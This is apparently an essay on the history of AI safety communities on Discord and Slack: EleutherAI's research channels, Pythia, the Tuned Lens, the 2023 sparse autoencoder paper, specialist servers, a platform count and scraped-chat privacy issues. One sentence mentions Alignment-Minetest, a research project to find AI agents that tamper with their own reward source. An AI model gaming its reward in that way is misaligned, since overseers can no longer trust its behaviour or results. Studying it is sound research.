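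The writer proposed a bot that would archive messages in bulk, with filters and privacy settings. A commenter pointed out that DiscordChatExporter could already download a whole channel or server. Another asked whether a language model could turn the chat into an organised knowledge base. An export of several years of messages is still in chronological order, and somebody has to do the harder work of organising it and working out which remarks were right.

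EleutherAI responds that its logs are searchable, which is true for anyone who joins the server. Search works well for members who remember a phrase or the name of a paper, but newcomers may not know which words the regulars used. A search result also puts them in the middle of a conversation, and the conclusion, if there is one, may be two hundred messages later.

Stampy's volunteers dealt with this by rewriting the conclusion as a page with its own address. That works best for questions that many people ask. A half-formed research idea like those posted at EleutherAI may interest only five readers, and nobody is likely to pay an editor to polish it. MIRI saved work by publishing the logs of its debates almost unedited, but it had only a few participants to consult.

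### Who else can read an open server

A programmer tried to make public Discord servers searchable by anyone through a tool called Searchcord. It showed chat histories without hiding who wrote them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*. The programmer explained in Searchcord's *Farewell!* that good books, songs and "smart people" were hard to find on Discord. Complaints about privacy soon took up most of the programmer's time. Anyone could have a server or message removed by sending a screenshot, and some people falsely claimed to be administrators to get other people's servers restored. The programmer closed the tool and recommended an alternative that includes only servers whose owners opt in.

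*Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Brazilian university, describes a much larger collection, with 2.05 billion messages by 4.74 million users. The researchers found 31,673 servers in Discovery, Discord's directory of public communities, and picked a tenth of them at random. They didn't need to join, because Discovery lets people read public messages from outside. For each server, they requested the list of public channels and then every message in them, going back as far as 2015.

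The paper is about Discord in general and doesn't discuss alignment servers. Its most common themes are games and YouTube. But any alignment server listed in Discovery at the time had about a one in ten chance of being in the sample. A careless remark made in an open channel in 2020, and meant only for the thirty people then online, could have been in a research archive in 2025.

Aquino and colleagues replaced usernames with invented ones and turned each account's ID number into a 12-character code. They left the text of the messages largely intact and conceded that no such process can guarantee anonymity. Messages can still identify people because they mention their jobs, their papers and each other's names. The codes may also offer weak protection. The same ID always produces the same code, and Aquino and colleagues don't mention adding a secret value to the calculation. Without one, anyone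 who knew a person's ID could work out the code and find everything that person had written in the sampled servers.

The researchers said they had followed Discord's rules for automated access. But Discord told reporters that collecting the messages without its written consent broke its terms of service, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*. The organisers of an academic conference later had the downloads suspended. A commenter who ran into the restriction then found a copy on the Internet Archive.

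## Research channels, specialist servers and student groups, 2022 to 2026

Stella Biderman thought EleutherAI's main problem in the summer of 2022 was that its members had stopped organising their research on the server. People had joined largely to be around researchers as they worked, even if they never contributed themselves, and now there was less research to watch.

From August, Biderman tried to bring projects back. She opened #interpretability-over-time for her project, Pythia, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run theirs in #improved-t5 and #k-diffusion. She also helped contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. According to EleutherAI, much of this depended on support from Stability AI, the company that had hired most of EleutherAI's image researchers.

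The group also had less reason to train large models itself. By the end of the year GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped from first place to a tie for sixth among freely available language models, the largest of which was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI's members could now spend their time studying models, which they said had always been the plan.

### Pythia and the Tuned Lens

Pythia is a set of language models, ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, for studying how models develop during training. This research requires copies of a model saved at different points in its training. EleutherAI had offered such copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. It released Pythia on 16 December 2022, and within a week two papers had cited it and a dozen people had got in touch to say they were excited about it. Members used Pythia to investigate why models memorise some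 of their training text and how they pick up social biases.

The Tuned Lens shows how a model's prediction changes from layer to layer. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a prediction of the next word. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to earlier layers, but the results can be misleading because those layers may encode information differently. The Tuned Lens therefore adds a small trained correction for each layer.

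Igor Ostrovsky, Biderman and Nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous inventor of the logit lens, developed the Tuned Lens in early 2022. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled until Nora Belrose took it over. Belrose had got involved with EleutherAI after a friend mentioned the research in the Pythia channel. Soon nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the channel was so crowded that EleutherAI gave interpretability its own section of the server.

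Other alignment research recovered more slowly because many of its researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI. One new project, Alignment-Minetest, aimed to modify an open-source block-building game so members could look for AI agents that tamper with the source of their own reward.

### The sparse autoencoder paper

A 2023 paper shows in more detail how a project could use the server. It deals with an old difficulty in interpretability, which is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many activations.

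Suppose a layer has only two activations but must store three concepts. Three directions on a flat surface can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, we measure how far the activations point along its direction and count negative results as zero. If one concept is present at strength 1, it reads as 1 and the other two read as 0. If two are present at strength 1, they partly cancel out and each reads as only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

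Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover such directions from two Pythia models. They trained a second, much smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. It works in two steps:

1. It converts a list of activations into a longer list of coefficients, one for each candidate direction. In one set of tests, 512 activations became 1,024 coefficients.
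2. It multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results, to get a copy of the original activations.

Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus α times the sum of the coefficients, none of which can be negative. The second term is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A larger α leaves fewer directions in use but makes the copy less accurate. The researchers also fixed the length of each direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

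To test whether the directions meant anything, the researchers had GPT-4 describe what each direction responded to, then had a language model use the description to predict the direction's response to other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Among the first five directions in one layer, the best score was 0.57, for a direction that responded mainly to the number 5. The worst was −0.11, for a direction described as "actions performed by a subject or object". On average, the directions scored much better than single neurons and older methods in the early layers, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The researchers thought the test might partly explain the decline, because a direction in a late layer is often easier to explain by its effect on the output.

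They also tested whether the model used the directions. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack, a model should predict "Bob". The researchers changed some of the coefficients to the values they would have had with Vanessa in place of Bob, then checked how closely the output matched the one for Vanessa. They needed fewer changes than with principal component analysis, a standard way of breaking data into components. But the autoencoder's imperfect copies limited how close the match could get.

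### How much credit did the server deserve?

Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in EleutherAI's channel for community research projects in June 2023, and the work moved there. Three main researchers worked on the paper for about four months before it came out in September, so they had probably started shortly before the thread opened.

Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Cunningham also listed MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Of the other two authors, Robert Huben listed no affiliation and Lee Sharkey listed Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London.

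Biderman later wrote on LessWrong that the paper was among the work that had interested Open Philanthropy before it recommended its grant. A reader was surprised that she counted it as EleutherAI's, having thought that people at Apollo did most of the work. The reader pointed out that the paper credited EleutherAI for computing power much as it credited OpenAI for access to GPT-4. Biderman replied by describing Cunningham's thread. She added that EleutherAI tells volunteers on any work it organises that they are welcome to use its name, and that three of the five authors had chosen to.

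The author list supports Biderman on the first point, since only one of the five was at Apollo. But volunteers can choose their affiliation, so it is weak evidence of what the server contributed. The method built on work that Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted on the Alignment Forum in 2022, and the server provided computing power and somewhere to work. It is hard to say whether the three would have finished the paper without the server.

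The server's role in recruiting people for later work is clearer. After the paper, Logan Riggs posted a long list of project ideas on the Alignment Forum and invited readers to #unsupervised-interp, the EleutherAI channel where the team was working. One idea was to find the smallest change that makes a model treat "Jane" as a male name. If "Jane" activates directions A and B while "Dave" activates B and C, a researcher could remove A and see whether the model still predicts "female". A commenter suggested further things to look for and promised to get in touch on Discord. When Biderman replied to the sceptical reader, she believed Cunningham had two more papers in progress and more than half a dozen people working on them.

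Riggs thought the team was "quite close" to finding all the features in one layer of a small version of GPT-2. The method has since had a mixed record. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the 2023 paper and later work that applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But in 2025 Belrose and two colleagues reported that transcoders, a related method, gave more interpretable results, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) addresses continuing problems with the original method's reliability. Researchers have also disagreed about whether simpler techniques are better for steering a model's behaviour. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page partly in rap verse, mentions papers on both sides.

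### Servers for a single subject

Louis Castricato had finished a project on EleutherAI's server about teaching models people's preferences, and felt limited by having only one Discord channel there. In 2022 he set up CarperAI to make free tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Within eight months it had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers.

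Others started separate servers for particular kinds of alignment research. Victor Levoso created one for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps a neural network uses to reach its output. In *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, he pointed out that 46 applicants to AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, had made the same interpretability project their first choice. Many could not get a place because too few people had proposed projects. Levoso thought anyone with basic computer science knowledge could learn enough to contribute, and he planned to lead one of the new projects. A commenter asked whether he knew about the interpretability channels at EleutherAI.

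The server soon had a reading group. Each week the organisers shortlisted four or five papers and members voted on which to discuss, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Reading Group*, an invitation posted when the group was 22 weeks old. Sometimes an author came to answer questions.

Membership eventually passed 3,000, but most members only read. In their Manifund funding application, *Mechanistic Interpretability Discord events and research*, the organisers admitted that the server had never been very active for its size. They were running it in their free time and wanted money for hackathons, projects and a newsletter. AISafety.com's directory of communities still rates the server "very active", so the directory's activity labels are probably generous.

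Discord was more central to the work of Timaeus, a research organisation that studies singular learning theory. The theory is a mathematical account of how learning systems behave when many different parameter settings produce the same results. When Timaeus launched, its staff worked remotely and collaborated mainly through online seminars and a Discord server called DevInterp, though they also met regularly at workshops and conferences.

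The directory lists the shard theory server as inactive. Shard theory proposes that human values grow out of many small habits of thought that rewards have reinforced in particular situations. Two of its main proponents, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, also took part in discussions at EleutherAI. Pope praised EleutherAI's server for being "wrong in interesting and useful ways", which he said was his best guess at what alignment research consists of.

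Other servers had little to do with discussing theory. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, has a server for participants. PauseAI, a movement that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, uses Discord alongside local chapters and four other online platforms. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it, also has a server.

### Student groups and a count by platform

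University groups mostly meet in person, and Discord gives some of them somewhere to talk between meetings. Princeton AI Alignment, which the directory lists under Discord, says on its *Community* page that it is open to anyone who believes AI safety is important, whatever their experience. It also refers visitors to groups at Cambridge, Harvard and MIT. McGill's equivalent group organises reading groups and hackathons during the semester. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* announced a map of more than 100 in-person AI safety communities worldwide.

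AISafety.com's *Communities* directory, which grew out of AED's early table, had just over 200 entries on 30 March 2026. The following count includes a group once for each platform it uses.

| Platform | Entries | Marked inactive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discord | 56 | 9 |
| Slack | 25 | 2 |
| Facebook | 16 | 2 |
| Telegram | 14 | 0 |
| WhatsApp | 14 | 0 |

Among active groups, 47 list Discord and 23 list Slack. Fifteen university groups list Discord and nine list Slack, including those at Stanford, Berkeley and Columbia. Most university groups list neither.

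Discord has the most groups, but it may not have the most users. The AI Alignment Slack is the biggest of these communities, according to the directory, and has "thousands of AI safety folks", according to AISafety.com's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. In the table, that workspace counts as one group, as does a Discord server for a single student club.

The table also leaves out private groups. A contributor to *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication Hubs* had heard of research groups with their own Discord servers and Slack channels, but gave few details because the groups' existence might not be public.

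### Did people move from Slack or Twitter?

In 2022, Slack gave communities on its free plan a good reason to leave. They had been able to see their latest 10,000 messages, but from 1 September they could see only the past 90 days, according to Slack's *Pricing changes for the Pro plan and updates to the free plan*, while Discord had no such limit.

The change hurt quiet groups most. Members of a workspace with 20 messages a day could previously look back 500 days. In workspaces with more than about 111 messages a day, members could see more history under the new rule. The LessWrong Slack, at its 2019 rate of 1,500 to 2,500 messages a week, would have reached the old limit in four to seven weeks, whereas under the new one its members could have looked back almost thirteen weeks. A later change was worse for everyone on the free plan. Slack said in *Updates to message and file history on free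 workspaces* that from 26 August 2024 it would permanently delete messages more than a year old.

In 2022, a graduate of a machine-learning course in Berkeley started a Slack workspace where people preparing for careers in AI safety could report their progress to each other. In the comments on *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)*, someone asked the founder to use Discord instead, complaining that Slack charged $8.75 per user per month to keep old messages visible. The commenter was also leading an effort to move other groups off Slack, under the slogan "Slack is hostile to open communities".

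The founder objected that Discord had poorer text formatting and no reply threads, and offered to pay for Slack if necessary. Another commenter pointed out that Discord had since added threads. This swayed the founder somewhat, but members voted 14 to 6 to stay on Slack.

The group faded anyway. Its founder later said this was because one person had designed it from the top down and it had nothing in particular for people to gather around. The founder did not cite the choice of platform as a reason. The founder contrasted the group with two Slack groups, one for users of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, and one for people taking ARENA, a technical training course.

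Effective altruists, who had dozens of Slack workspaces with little activity, dealt with the same problem in 2023, when organisers merged several of them into one that already had a paid plan and a full-time community organiser. A month later, activity was still twice as high as before the merger, according to *EA Anywhere Slack*. An administrator later reported more than 500 weekly active members.

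The case for a general migration from Slack to Discord is weak. The directory marks an invitation-only Slack for people building the field's infrastructure as inactive, while AED's Discord server is active, which is a small hint of such a move in AED's circle. But the two may have served different people, and nobody seems to have documented a switch.

There is even less evidence of a move from Twitter to Discord. EleutherAI started a new Twitter account during its revival in 2022 to tell people what was happening on its Discord server. The account was meant to attract people to the server, and they could join without leaving Twitter.

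### EleutherAI in 2026

The *Communities* directory listed EleutherAI's server as "very active" in March 2026. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, an undated page, reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 "community researchers" (possibly counted among the members), in over 30 countries. The organisation has distributed more than $1 million to community projects. It also runs an annual five-week online research programme in which staff and experienced members mentor people with little research experience.

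EleutherAI doesn't define "active" or give an earlier figure, so it is unclear whether the server is busier than it was before the 2022 lull.
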